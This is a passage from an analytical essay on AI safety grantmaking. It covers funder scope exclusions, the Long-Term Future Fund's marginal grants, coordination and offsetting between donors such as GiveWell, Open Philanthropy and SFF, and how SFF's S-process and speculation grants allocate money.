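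Muehlhauser said that each of these donors declines most of the recommendations they receive, but that one or more of them often funds the project. If Coefficient has recommended an applicant to several donors and the applicant still has no money, those donors have also declined. Our evaluator should ask about their reasons too before she concludes that the project lacks funding only because it is outside Coefficient's scope.

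Exclusions can also end. On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was now open to work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy grants, case by case. *Lightcone Commons*, the 2026 announcement of the grant round that Habryka's organisation runs, tentatively listed about $5 million from Moskovitz. An applicant Good Ventures rejected as out of scope in 2024 might now succeed, so another funder is more likely to pay for her work than the old refusal suggests.

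A list of projects that Coefficient's staff would have funded if the donor had been willing is the most useful thing Coefficient could publish. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, by a volunteer adviser who had helped several groups raise money, asked for such a list. In the invented example, half of the proposals are outside the donor's scope, 10 of them good and 40 bad. If the staff evaluated these anyway, they would approve 7 of the good ones and 4 of the bad ones. A project on the list would then have a 64 percent chance of being good, eight times the chance for a project that the funder had refused on quality. It would also have no money from the largest donor. Coefficient might reasonably hesitate to publicize its disagreements with the family that supplies most of its budget, and applicants might not want to appear on the list.

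### The claim that outside donors can do two to five times better

Coefficient Giving already makes such recommendations privately to the donors it advises. On October 2, 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it wrote that it could typically offer outside donors opportunities it believed were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding.

In principle, an outside donor could plausibly find better marginal opportunities among projects outside Good Ventures' scope. Good Ventures funds projects within its scope until the remaining ones fall below its bar, while some of the best projects outside its scope may have no funding, and an outside donor can start with those. Stein-Perlman likewise thinks that flexible donors often have better marginal opportunities than donors with unusual constraints, although he warns that many of his observations aren't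 based on experience.

Coefficient gave several reasons for the claim, some of which support it better than others. The limits on Good Ventures' scope support it, as does the point about policy groups, because a group working in Europe gains more from an identifiably European donor. Some grantees also limit the share of their budget they take from one source.

Coefficient also argued that other funders could correct its blind spots. That is a good reason for independent funders to exist, but it can't explain the value of opportunities that Coefficient recommends, because Coefficient has evidently seen those. Its last argument was that AI safety as a whole has too little money, and it estimated that philanthropy spent about 20 times as much on climate change. If this shortage makes a new donor's grants more valuable, it also makes Good Ventures' marginal grants more valuable, so the ratio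 between their values need not change.

The main example was conservative groups working on AI policy, but less than a year earlier Muehlhauser had said that money was not the constraint there. He said that millions of dollars, and maybe tens of millions, were available for right-of-center work, and that after years of searching his team had found only a few projects that cleared its bar. If that was still true in October 2025, another donor would have added little, however effective the existing projects were. Habryka had disputed Muehlhauser's account at the time, saying that Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do such work. More good groups may also have appeared by then. The day before it published the claim, Open Philanthropy had announced that Good Ventures was widening its scope in this area.

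Coefficient is well placed to make the comparison because it sees both Good Ventures' marginal grants and the projects Good Ventures turns down. But it was also seeking to advise donors who give at least $250,000 a year, and it published no calculation. Readers can't tell whether the range describes a typical recommendation or the best few, or whether it accounts for what other donors would have done.

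The growth in funding since then could have moved the ratio in either direction. As an invented example, suppose Good Ventures' marginal grant was worth 5 and the best project open to outside donors was worth 20, a ratio of four. If Good Ventures spends more and its marginal grant falls to 4, the ratio rises to five. If outside donors also spend more and fund the best of the excluded projects, so that the best one left is worth 8, the ratio falls to two. Both kinds of spending have grown. Coefficient expects to commit far more to AI in 2026 than in 2025, and Longview and Macroscopic will also give far more if they meet their targets.

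I would not apply the 2025 range to an ordinary grant in late 2026.

Donors whose politics or location gives them access to funding opportunities that Good Ventures lacks may still do several times better. There is no particular reason to expect this for a donor supporting technical research at a well-known group, because Good Ventures is willing to fund the same work.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's case for filling gaps

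In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund argued that it was the only organisation working at scale to fund early-career researchers outside the AI companies, help people change careers, and back projects that other funders found too strange or too risky for their reputations. The fund said it could take over some of the grants when Good Ventures left an area for reasons other than expected impact. It thought the work needed well over $1 million a year, since $1 million paid for only about ten people.

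The fund supported its case with unusually specific descriptions of its marginal grants. In August 2023, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, ranked six months of applications and worked out which ones the fund would support at different budgets. Fund managers scored each application from −5 to +5, and the fund approved those whose average score passed a threshold. Zhang and Parikh then combined real applications into fictional ones to protect the applicants.

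| Money raised over six months | Example of a grant the fund would add |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | $55,000 for a computer scientist to study how advanced models fail |
| $1 million | $7,500 for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety |
| $5 million | $15,000 to translate a series of essays on AI into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | $58,000 for a firm to teach communication to staff of longtermist groups |
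| $10 million | $2,000 for a student to present a paper the managers thought unimportant |

The fund's threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023. By August it was 2.9, because donations had fallen while applications had improved. A project that averaged 2.7 would have received money in July but not in August. The August refusal would not have meant that the fund thought the project was bad, so another funder needs to know both who refused an applicant and when.

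In November 2023 the fund described ten of the most promising applications that it had recently turned down for lack of money, again in fictional form. Together they would have cost $467,000. The largest was $130,000 for a year of independent alignment research. One of the smallest was $10,000 for an immigration lawyer, so that a British specialist in AI ethics could become eligible for jobs in the US government. Few large foundations would evaluate a request like that, and if the fund judged it correctly, a small donor could have achieved a lot by funding it.

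A later list, the Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary*, is harder to use because it doesn't reveal which of its nine cases the fund narrowly accepted and which it narrowly rejected. The cases range from $6,000 for weekend research on making language models easier to interpret to $175,000 for a three-year PhD. Other funders had also paid for part of two of the nine, a book on international AI law and a doctorate on the security of biotechnology.

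These lists show what the fund would have funded with more money, but the fund published them in appeals for donations, and they don't include what happened to the applicants it rejected. So they can't establish how often its grants supported work that would otherwise have gone unfunded.

Some evidence counts against the fund's case. About 40 percent of its money had historically come from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, so it often contributed a second set of evaluators more than new money. That is still useful if the two sets of evaluators disagree, and it let Open Philanthropy reach applicants too small for its own staff to assess. The fund also acknowledged in 2024 that training programmes had taken over much of the work of helping people start careers, and it closed in 2026 partly because other funders' programmes had grown.

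Applicants may still have trouble getting small grants. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, which is a fundraising appeal, argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. BlueDot now makes many small grants, but its average grant is only about $7,200, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund's was $34,600 in the year to March 2023. The funding gap has therefore probably narrowed more for very small requests than for people who need a year's salary.

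Some projects are unfunded because nobody has asked for money, so there is no refusal for an evaluator to count against them. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, a grantmaker who gave away a small budget through Manifund reports that three grantees requested money only because he encouraged them to. He thought that Open Philanthropy had "sort of" passed on two other projects he supported, but added that it was complicated.

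## How separate funders wait, offset and split

Two funders can leave a project unfunded even though both want it to exist. Each may hope the other will pay, so that it can spend its own money on something else.

Suppose two funders, A and B, both give the researcher's $150,000 project a score of 9, and each has another use for the money that scores 6. Each funder's total is the project's full value, whoever pays for it, plus the value of what its own remaining money achieves elsewhere. If both agree to pay, they share the cost. The table gives A's total first and B's second.

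| | B pays | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 12, 12 | 9, 15 |
| A waits | 15, 9 | 6, 6 |

If A expects B to pay, A does better by waiting, because it gets 15 units instead of 12. If A expects B to wait, A does better by paying, because it gets 9 instead of 6. B faces the same choice, and the table gives no reason for one rather than the other to pay. When neither can predict the other, the standard game theory solution is for each to pay half the time, which makes paying and waiting equally attractive to the other. In a quarter of cases, both wait and the project gets nothing. Each funder averages 10.5 units, compared with 12 if they always shared the cost.

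Economists call this game "chicken", after two drivers who steer towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. *How to spend 100x more on safety*, by the prediction market company Manifold, lists "funder chicken" among the pitfalls of current AI safety grants. Donors can reach the same result without waiting. *Philanthropic coordination*, by Effective Altruism Concepts, describes two donors who each give to their second-favourite charity, so neither funds the one they both like best.

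The problem is worse if each funder's alternative scores 10. A funder would then get 9 units from paying alone and at least 10 from waiting, so neither would ever pay alone. If they shared the cost, each would get 14. A funder that compared the project only with its own bar would reject it, even though both could gain by funding it together.

In both versions, each funder places no value on what the other would do with its money. If A and B each valued either funder's alternative at 6 units, each would get 15 units whichever of them paid, and the only mistake would be for both to wait.

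### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell had a problem with donors to its recommended charities having a reason to wait for each other to give. *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) imagines two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap. If either learns of the other's plan, that donor has a reason to give nothing, so both gain by hiding their plans and waiting. GiveWell's ideal solution was for them to be honest with each other and pay half each.

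In the comments, Michelle Hutchinson suggested that one donor could instead fund the whole charity while the other funded the next-best charity, which they would choose together. This requires the two donors to have similar values, but it means fewer transactions. That is an advantage for a $150,000 grant, because splitting it would take up staff time at two funders for one small project.

GiveWell first had to decide when Good Ventures should give. Good Ventures planned to give a bit more than GiveWell expected from all individual donors combined. If it had waited until the end of December, when most individuals give, it could have topped up each charity to GiveWell's exact target. But every individual's gift to a charity would then have reduced Good Ventures' gift to the same charity. Good Ventures therefore announced its grants before the giving season began. GiveWell also decided not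 to publish frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, and to make an announcement only when a charity was sure to receive as much as it could use.

GiveWell then had to deal with a donor who planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought the charity could use at most $6.3 million, while the donor put the limit at $8.3 million. If GiveWell fully accounted for the planned gift, it would steer other donors elsewhere and the charity would raise about $6.3 million, with or without the gift. If the donor had not told GiveWell about the gift until the end of the season, the charity would have raised about $7.3 million. GiveWell set its target halfway between these two totals, at $6.8 million.

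The $1 million gift therefore added $500,000 to the charity's total. The donor would still have added more by not disclosing the gift, but GiveWell had halved the penalty for disclosing it.

Later that month, GiveWell offered similar terms to any donor who disagreed with its targets and could verify a gift. It was hesitant to offset gifts from donors who liked a charity more than GiveWell did, but much less hesitant when the charity couldn't productively use more money. It expected a few donors to wait or not report their gifts, but thought this would be a minor problem.

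### Good Ventures' fixed share

A year later, GiveWell chose a more general rule. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three approaches to sharing costs with individual donors:

- Good Ventures could wait and fill whatever gaps remained, which would leave individuals with no reason to give.
- It could match individual gifts dollar for dollar, which would encourage them but let individuals decide where its money went.
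- It could commit to a "fair share" of each gap and give that amount regardless of what others did.

GiveWell chose the third approach, which it called "splitting". It made an exception for $24.9 million of "must-fund" gaps, which it wanted Good Ventures to fill completely whatever the effect on other donors. Good Ventures would give either that amount or half of a larger set of gaps, whichever was greater. Half of the larger set (about $89 million) came to $44.4 million. GiveWell assigned the money to the gaps in order of priority rather than paying half of each.

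In the first payoff table, splitting would work if A committed to giving $75,000 and no more, and B believed it. If half the money achieves nothing on its own, B gets 12 units by paying the rest and only 6 by refusing, so B no longer gains by waiting. But A has to be willing to leave the project half-funded if B refuses. GiveWell accepted that splitting would sometimes leave good opportunities underfunded.

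According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016*, the economist hadn't come across the approach before but thought it was defensible because the large funder would move first and give everyone else a clear target. He also warned that if Good Ventures simply filled whatever gaps remained, individual donors might take a couple of years to realise that their gifts made no difference. So if donors don't react in the first year, a funder that offsets other people's grants can't conclude that the policy is harmless.

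The same notes outline a compromise in which the large funder pays half, waits to see what others give, and then fills half of what is left. Suppose a project needs $100,000 and the large funder starts with $50,000. If others give nothing, it adds $25,000 and the project gets $75,000. If others give $20,000, it adds $15,000 and the project gets $85,000. Each dollar from other funders therefore raises the project's total by 50 cents.

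The choice of 50 percent was controversial. Hoffman argued in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* that Good Ventures' fair share was probably more than 80 percent, because it was so much larger than GiveWell's other donors. He also thought the approach was needlessly adversarial, because it protected Good Ventures against donors who hadn't yet tried to take advantage of it.

*How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, a forum discussion, quotes a reply from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky expected individual giving to grow, but to grow less if Good Ventures always paid in full. Basing the split on current giving would have brought back the incentives he wanted to avoid. The opening post countered that more large donors might also appear, and that small donors would have more reason to look for new charities if large donors paid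 in full for known ones. Karnofsky said his side's view of how these effects balanced was a guess.

The argument over shares matters even more in AI safety. Coefficient Giving's 2026 total is nearly 16 times SFF's, so if they split a $400,000 project in proportion to their totals, SFF would pay about $24,000, compared with $200,000 if they split it equally.

Over several years, splitting can also let a large funder offset most of a small donor's gift. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that a gap left unfilled this year may carry over to the next. Suppose a large funder pays half of a charity's remaining gap every year, and a small donor gives $100,000. Next year's gap is $100,000 smaller, so the large funder gives $50,000 less. It gives $25,000 less the year after, and $12,500 less the year after that, for a total offset of $87,500 in three years.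 This happens only if the whole gap carries over, so a project that must happen this year or never avoids the problem.

Good Ventures used this rule for only one year to set its gifts to GiveWell's top charities. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) recommended giving them $50 million, based mainly on Good Ventures' own priorities. He still favoured splitting as the default for the hardest coordination problems, but he thought he had spent too much time on these problems in 2016 and too little on how much good the money would do if Good Ventures saved it.

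### The $200,000 grant

One publicly reported case of offsetting in AI safety involves Open Philanthropy and SFF. In 2024, a reader commented on Open Philanthropy's forum review of its recent work, relaying a story from a source they trusted. According to the story, Open Philanthropy had promised a grant to an AI safety project, but before it paid, SFF promised the project money too, and Open Philanthropy cut its own grant by the same amount. The reader called this unacceptable but asked whether some context was missing.

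Open Philanthropy had broken no promise, and the reader later apologised for getting the order of events wrong. An anonymous person involved in the project explained that it had applied to Open Philanthropy and was in active discussions in late 2022 or early 2023, when it received $200,000 through SFF's speculation grants. SFF's grantmakers can award these before a funding round finishes. Open Philanthropy then offered to fund the project's lower budget, minus the $200,000.

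The grantee could roughly understand why Open Philanthropy wanted to give less once other money had arrived, but objected that it had reduced its grant by the full amount of SFF's without even talking to SFF. This left Open Philanthropy with $200,000 more for its other priorities, while SFF's grant had done nothing extra for SFF's priorities. The grantee regretted not making clear that some of SFF's money wasn't restricted to the programme Open Philanthropy was funding. Open Philanthropy may therefore have deducted money that the project could have used for something else.

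An Open Philanthropy employee replied to the first version of the story that colleagues couldn't identify the project. The employee agreed that fully offsetting another funder's grant "after agreeing to fund something" was generally not good, but wanted to know more. In the corrected account, Open Philanthropy hadn't yet agreed to anything when the SFF money arrived, so the employee's comment wasn't an admission about this case. That account comes from one anonymous grantee, although another commenter had also heard about the case.

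The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deducts speculation grants from its final grants. In its round for the second half of 2023, it recommended $410,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, which had already received a $250,000 speculation grant, so SFF had $160,000 left to pay (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Recipients kept the full speculation grant even if it was larger than the final recommendation. The Topos Institute, for example, kept $70,000 when the recommendation was $4,000.

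SFF also took account of grants from Lightspeed, which had set its amounts first. Jaan Tallinn was the largest donor to both, so these deductions mostly stopped him from paying twice for the same thing. By contrast, when Open Philanthropy deducted SFF's $200,000, one donor's money replaced another's.

### Comparing the rules

Commenters on the 2024 case proposed several rules for such situations. Suppose the first funder thinks a project should get $400,000 in total, and the second thinks it should get $200,000. The last column assumes the second funder isn't interested.

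| Rule | First funder pays | Second funder pays | Total | Total without the second funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offsetting | $400,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Full offsetting | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Half offsetting | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Equal share, if both join | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Equal share, fixed in advance | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
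| Each pays half its preferred level | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |

With no offsetting, the project gets more than either funder thinks it should. Under full offsetting, the second funder's grant adds nothing to the project, which gets $400,000 either way. Under half offsetting, the compromise GiveWell made with the $1 million donor, the second funder's $200,000 adds $100,000 to the project and frees $100,000 for the first funder.

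Two funders can split a grant equally in two ways. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suggested that the first funder could promise the full amount but lower its grant to half if another funder joined later. The project can then start immediately, but the second funder's money again adds nothing to the project's total funding. If the first funder instead commits to half and never pays more, as Good Ventures did, all of the second funder's money adds to the total, but the project may end up only half funded.

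Both versions also require the funders to agree on the budget. In practice, two donors who support the same groups can give very unequal shares. For its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $19,000 from Tallinn and $1 million from Moskovitz for the research group Dovetail, but $2,049,000 from Tallinn and $727,000 from Moskovitz for Atlas Computing.

The last rule comes from Oliver Habryka, who said he had generally followed it when recommending grants for SFF and Lightspeed. Each funder pays half the amount it thinks the project should get, so the total is halfway between their preferred levels. Compared with full offsetting, the first funder still pays $200,000, but the second keeps $100,000 for its own priorities. This addresses the complaint the grantee made on SFF's behalf, but the project gets $100,000 less.

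Habryka described the rule for two funders that give about the same amount each year, but Open Philanthropy and SFF did not. The rule also depends on both funders being honest about their preferred funding levels. If the first funder in the example claimed to want $600,000, it would pay $300,000 and the second would add $100,000. The first would get the $400,000 total it really wanted while paying less than it would have alone.

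### Why a funder might offset

Nanda thought a project could do worse with too much money. Suppose Open Philanthropy gives $100,000 to a project that it thinks would suffer if it tried to grow faster. If SFF then adds another $100,000, Open Philanthropy could come to see its own grant as harmful. Nanda said several AI safety projects had tried to scale up too quickly, but he didn't name any.

More often, extra money achieves very little. Nanda was the FTX grantee whose salary Open Philanthropy topped up after another funder had covered part of it. He found this "extremely reasonable" because he had no real use for more. The reader who had raised the $200,000 case agreed once Nanda explained the circumstances.

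GiveWell's distinction between a charity that can't use more money and one that a donor merely likes more is a good test here. Nanda's grant passes it easily. The $200,000 case is less clear, because Open Philanthropy offered to fund the lower of at least two budgets. The project presumably had plans for the larger budget, and the $200,000 could have moved it in that direction. Open Philanthropy may have doubted that the team could manage a larger programme, which would justify offsetting. If it just thought the extra activities fell below its bar, it was replacing SFF's judgement of the project with its own.

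Offsetting also lets a funder spend money on something else when a project is already well funded. A funder that never offsets will sometimes pay for one project's third year of reserves while another project has no money. But this justifies reducing a grant only to the extent that the other project is better, and it doesn't explain why the funder that offsets should get all of the savings.

### What offsetting costs

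An applicant whose funders offset each other has a reason to hide grants. In the example, full offsetting leaves a project with $400,000 if it reveals the second grant and $600,000 if it hides it, so honesty costs the project $200,000. Half offsetting reduces this cost to $100,000. If the first funder fixes its share in advance, the cost disappears, because that funder pays the same amount either way.

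Habryka's rule looks worst on this measure, since an honest project gets only $300,000. But it is meant for funders who talk to each other directly, and they would usually find out about the second grant anyway.

Lying about other funding is risky for applicants in a small field. Funders ask about other money on their forms, SFF publishes most of its grants, and an applicant caught lying could lose the trust of several funders. Applicants can get much the same result honestly by waiting for the first funder's payment before applying to a second. Either way, the funders learn of each other's involvement too late to agree on a sensible total.

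Full offsetting can also discourage an applicant from raising more money. If the first funder has offered $400,000 and will deduct any other grant, applying to a second funder takes several weeks and brings in no extra money. Applying to the second is still useful before the first has decided, because the first may refuse.

Offsetting changes what other funders' grants buy. SFF meant its $200,000 to support one project, but the grant in effect paid for whatever Open Philanthropy did with the money it saved. Unless SFF valued that nearly as much as the project, it had reason to avoid projects that Open Philanthropy might fund. Avoiding them isn't always harmful, because funders can divide the work. Coefficient Giving, for example, refers projects outside Good Ventures' scope to other donors.

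The danger is that nobody else examines the projects that the largest funder might support. Hoffman reported several cases of people who were reluctant to investigate a giving opportunity because they worried about interfering with Open Philanthropy. He thought this loss of attention was more serious than the loss of money. If Open Philanthropy rejected a project or never looked at it, no one else would have an informed opinion of it. He suggested that Open Philanthropy publish lists of the investigations it had planned, started or abandoned. These lists would also help with the waiting game, because other funders would have less to guess about.

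If two funders both wait three months to see what the other does, they lose 12 units at the 4 units a month assumed earlier for the researcher's method. That loss outweighs the benefit of dividing the $150,000 precisely between them, so a funder that can decide quickly should usually do so and negotiate over the cost afterwards.

### Choosing a rule

For a single salary or another fixed cost, full offsetting is the best rule, as long as the applicant knows about it before applying elsewhere. The researcher's funders could split her $150,000, but it would be simpler for one to pay it all and the other to fund its next choice. They could take turns paying for later projects to share the burden fairly.

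For an organisation that could use more money, offsetting half is usually better. The first funder could promise the full amount immediately and say that it will reduce its own grant by half of whatever other funders later give for the same work. The organisation can then start hiring, and it gains from every additional grant it reports. If the team might grow too fast, the funder should also name the largest total budget it would support and deduct in full anything above that.

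Two funders of similar size that can talk to each other could use Habryka's rule, which is especially useful when they agree that a project is good but disagree about how big it should be. For funders of very different sizes, paying in proportion to their budgets is fairer, but the smaller funder's share may then be too small to justify the staff time needed to evaluate the project.

A large funder can't negotiate with hundreds of small donors, so it should commit in advance to a fixed share and warn them if their giving now will reduce its grant next year. But if only one funder can support an urgent project in time, that funder should pay in full, because leaving half the gap open could end the project. Good Ventures did this for its must-fund gaps.

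Open Philanthropy's case was closest to the second situation, in which the organisation could have used a larger budget. Deducting half of SFF's grant would have given the project $100,000 more and left Open Philanthropy $100,000 to spend elsewhere. But Open Philanthropy should have called SFF first, since the two funders might have had different plans for the same team.

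## Deciding together: the S-process and shared grant rounds

Two funders can agree by phone on how to share one project, but a dozen evaluators need another method to divide money among more than a hundred applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses an algorithm. Its evaluators, called recommenders, state how much they would value giving each applicant more money, and the algorithm calculates the grants from their answers. SFF calls this the S-process, short for "simulation process", because funders and evaluators can try out many allocations before anyone pays.

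### From curves to grants

An evaluator starts by drawing a marginal value function for each applicant, a curve that shows how much she thinks each additional dollar is worth. In 2021 she set the curve by choosing the value of the first dollar, the maximum amount the applicant could use, and how the curve bent between those points. Funders draw similar curves for the evaluators, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). For example, a funder might want one evaluator to direct the first million dollars and then prefer to bring in a second.

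According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the algorithm has evaluators take turns distributing money, each according to her own curves. Money that others have already given a project moves her further along its curve, so her money always goes to the best remaining use by her own scores. In 2021, each turn distributed $1,000.

Evaluators see the provisional grants, vote on which applicants to discuss, and redraw their curves until the last meeting ends. Funders can then adjust the final amounts and may also make grants the process didn't recommend.

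The shape of a curve can matter as much as the evaluator's opinion of the project. Suppose a project can use $200,000, and she draws a straight line from 10 for the first dollar down to zero at $200,000. If her money runs out when the next-best dollar elsewhere is worth 5, the project gets only $100,000. To give it the full $200,000, she has to bend the curve or pretend the project could use $400,000. Applicants therefore gain by claiming they could spend more.

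### Two evaluators and three projects

Suppose Ana and Ben each direct $150,000, taking turns to allocate $50,000 at a time. They are considering three projects: the researcher's project, a tool for auditing AI models, and a training course. The table shows how much each of them values the first, second and third $50,000 given to each project.

| Project | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
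| Research | 10, 8, 3 | 9, 7, 3 |
| Audit tool | 7, 6, 4 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Training course | 2, 1, 0 | 6, 5, 4 |

Ana goes first and gives $50,000 to the research. Ben also likes the research best, but its first $50,000 is now covered. He values its second $50,000 at 7 and the first $50,000 for the course at 6, so he gives to the research too. A third $50,000 for the research is worth 3 to each of them, so Ana spends her other two turns on the audit tool and Ben spends his on the course. Each project ends up with $100,000.

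On his own, Ben would have given the research $100,000 and the course $50,000. Because Ana funded the research, he moved $50,000 of his research money to the course. If the two had worked at separate foundations without talking, the research would have received $200,000, which is $50,000 more than the researcher asked for, and the other two projects would have had $50,000 each.

A funder can also ask what another $50,000 would do. If it goes through Ana, it pays for the third $50,000 of the audit tool. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, Oliver Habryka, who helped build the software, explained that funders choose their totals last and can see which grants another million dollars would add. Within the round, a funder can find the counterfactual by running the program twice and comparing the results.

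The program can't do this for funders who aren't taking part. Suppose an outside donor gives the research $50,000 before the round, and both evaluators know. Ana pays for the second $50,000, and Ben's money goes straight to the course. The research and the audit tool still get $100,000 each, but the course gets $150,000, so the donor's money has in effect gone to the course. If the donor had waited for the results, the research would have ended up with $150,000.

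The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s list of further funding opportunities suits donors who wait. SFF publishes the list after the evaluators have finished, so a gift can't displace that round's money, but it may still reduce what the same organisation gets from the next round.

A large outside funder is harder to account for. If Coefficient Giving is considering the research, Ana has to guess how likely it is to pay and lower her curve by hand. The 2026 main round and the first round of Lightcone Commons, which uses a similar process, come to about $109 million on current figures. That is about 6 percent of the 2026 total in Manifund's table, so evaluators still have to guess where most of the field's money will go.

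### Leaving a project for a colleague

Ana could do better by pretending that she doesn't want the research. Ben would then pay for $100,000 of it himself, and she could spend her whole $150,000 on the audit tool. The result would be worth 37 units instead of 34 by her scores, but 26 instead of 30 by Ben's. Ben has the same incentive to pretend. If they both do, the research gets nothing and the totals fall to 20 and 19, so the game of chicken between separate funders can also happen inside a round.

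Habryka told Chen that funders should move last partly for this reason. They can check each evaluator's reasoning to see whether anyone has ranked a project low because they expect a colleague to fund it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in SFF's process four times, thinks evaluators can play honestly and get good results. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that people can game the process somewhat, but not without being obvious about it, and he praises SFF for shutting out those who try.

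He is probably right about an evaluator who suddenly drops a project everyone knows she likes. But a curve that is slightly too low would be much harder to catch, especially in a round with more than 200 applications. Honesty in these rounds probably depends more on evaluators wanting to cooperate and be invited back than on the algorithm.

### One enthusiastic evaluator is enough

The process generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund warns readers not to treat its grants as the group's average opinion. Favouring strong individual support helps unusual projects, but it also means a bad project can get funded if any one of several evaluators overrates it.

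The invented evaluators from the discussion of refusals each approve 70 percent of good proposals and 10 percent of bad ones, and one proposal in five is good. Of the proposals a single evaluator approves, 64 percent are good. If six evaluators judged independently, almost every good proposal would have at least one supporter, but so would 47 percent of the bad ones. Out of 100 proposals, about 20 good and 37 bad ones would have support, so only 35 percent of the supported proposals would be good.

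The real process should do better, because an evaluator with a limited budget has to give up something else to fund a doubtful project, and her colleagues may talk her out of it. The extra bad grants matter most when a project could do harm. But in 2021 evaluators could not enter negative values, so the algorithm treated an evaluator who thought a project dangerous the same as one who thought it useless.

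Evaluators can publicly disown a grant, and SFF marks this with an asterisk in its results. In 2025, the company Ovelle Bio had two asterisks beside its name but still got a recommendation of $667,000.

The 2025 results also show that a few people can account for most of a large grant recommendation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, received a recommendation of $1,607,000, of which $1,561,000 came from one group of three evaluators. The other evaluators may have liked it too, but they had less reason to add money once it had that much.

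SFF partly offsets this with its "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves and recommends grants alongside the human evaluators. In 2025 it accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI, and the human evaluators together accounted for the other $243,000. One would expect this split for an organisation that many evaluators like but few put first.

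### Speculation grants

A project that needs money in April can't wait for an annual round that ends in September. SFF therefore gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for speculation grants, which they can approve at any time. Their combined budget is about $20 million, according to Manifund, up from $4 million when the programme started.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025, of which $6.15 million had already gone out as speculation grants. Another $0.59 million in speculation grants exceeded what the round later recommended. By these figures, evaluators endorsed about 91 percent of the money paid early. The true share may be lower if the figures leave out organisations that got nothing from the round.

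Speculation grants make it harder to say who caused a project to start. Suppose a speculator gives our researcher $50,000 in April and the round recommends $150,000 in September. SFF deducts the $50,000 from its grant, so she gets $150,000 in total, as she would have without the speculator. The speculator has brought the project forward by five months, which is worth 20 units at the 4 units a month assumed earlier. If the round had recommended only $20,000, she would have kept the full $50,000, and the speculator would also have added $30,000 to her funding.

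The speculator may also have got her into the round. A speculation grant guarantees that evaluators will consider an application, and over 95 percent of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had one. Evaluators can admit an application without one, but Habryka wouldn't feel comfortable telling applicants that the grant is optional.

A small early grant can therefore matter far more than its size suggests. In 2025 the research organisation PIBBSS received $20,000 from speculators before the round recommended $1,014,000. If nobody else would have let PIBBSS into the round, those speculators made a very large difference. But other speculators could have done so, and the evaluators still had to decide whether to recommend the money.

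### The 2026 main round

The Future of Life Institute and Tallinn both funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round in the second half of 2023, when SFF listed about $1.5 million from the institute for four organisations. Manifund is therefore wrong to call the 2026 main round, which Tallinn and Moskovitz funded together, the first SFF round with more than one funder.

The 2026 round recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants, a little over half of it Tallinn's money. Twelve evaluators worked in a main track and two smaller ones for projects that promote freedom or fairness. The table compares their recommendations with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's estimates for 2026.

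| Who recommended the money | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6 evaluators) | $14.97M | $10M to $20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom Track (3 evaluators) | $13.99M | $2M to $4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness Track (3 evaluators) | $1.80M | $2M to $4M | $8.02M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $3.58M | no estimate | $10.40M |

The curves of the three Freedom Track evaluators determined how half the money was distributed, an average of more than $10 million per evaluator, compared with about $2.2 million in the Main Track. This difference probably reflects the funders' trust in particular evaluators more than their interest in freedom. Evaluators in every track can consider any eligible application (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *S-Process Tracks*, 2026). In 2025, the Freedom Track evaluators recommended $13.99 million, but applications aimed at freedom alone received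 only $1.11 million from all the evaluators combined.

In the announcements that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has published since 2019, no round fell below its estimated range, and every round since late 2022 exceeded it. The round in the second half of 2023 did so only because SFF counted the grants from Lightspeed. The 2026 round exceeded its range by more than any earlier round, reaching more than twice the top of the range.

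Other funders should read SFF's estimates as a minimum. A grantmaker who believed the 2026 estimate would have underestimated the chance that SFF would fund a project, and so overestimated what her own grant would add.

The evaluators had too little time. SFF expects each of them to spend about 30 hours, which is less than nine minutes for each of the more than 200 applications. Mowshowitz reported spending more than 30 hours every time, sometimes several times more, and still feeling short of time. He said much of his time went to procedures that made evaluators go through every application repeatedly, and that the process was "clearly breaking down".

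There was also a dispute over which grants SFF would allow. Habryka told Chen that SFF had blocked all speculation grants to advocacy organisations, after about 25 of them had in effect heard that the money was coming. He guessed that this had delayed $5 million to $6 million, with a range of $3 million to $10 million. He was planning a competing platform at the time, so his account needs independent confirmation.

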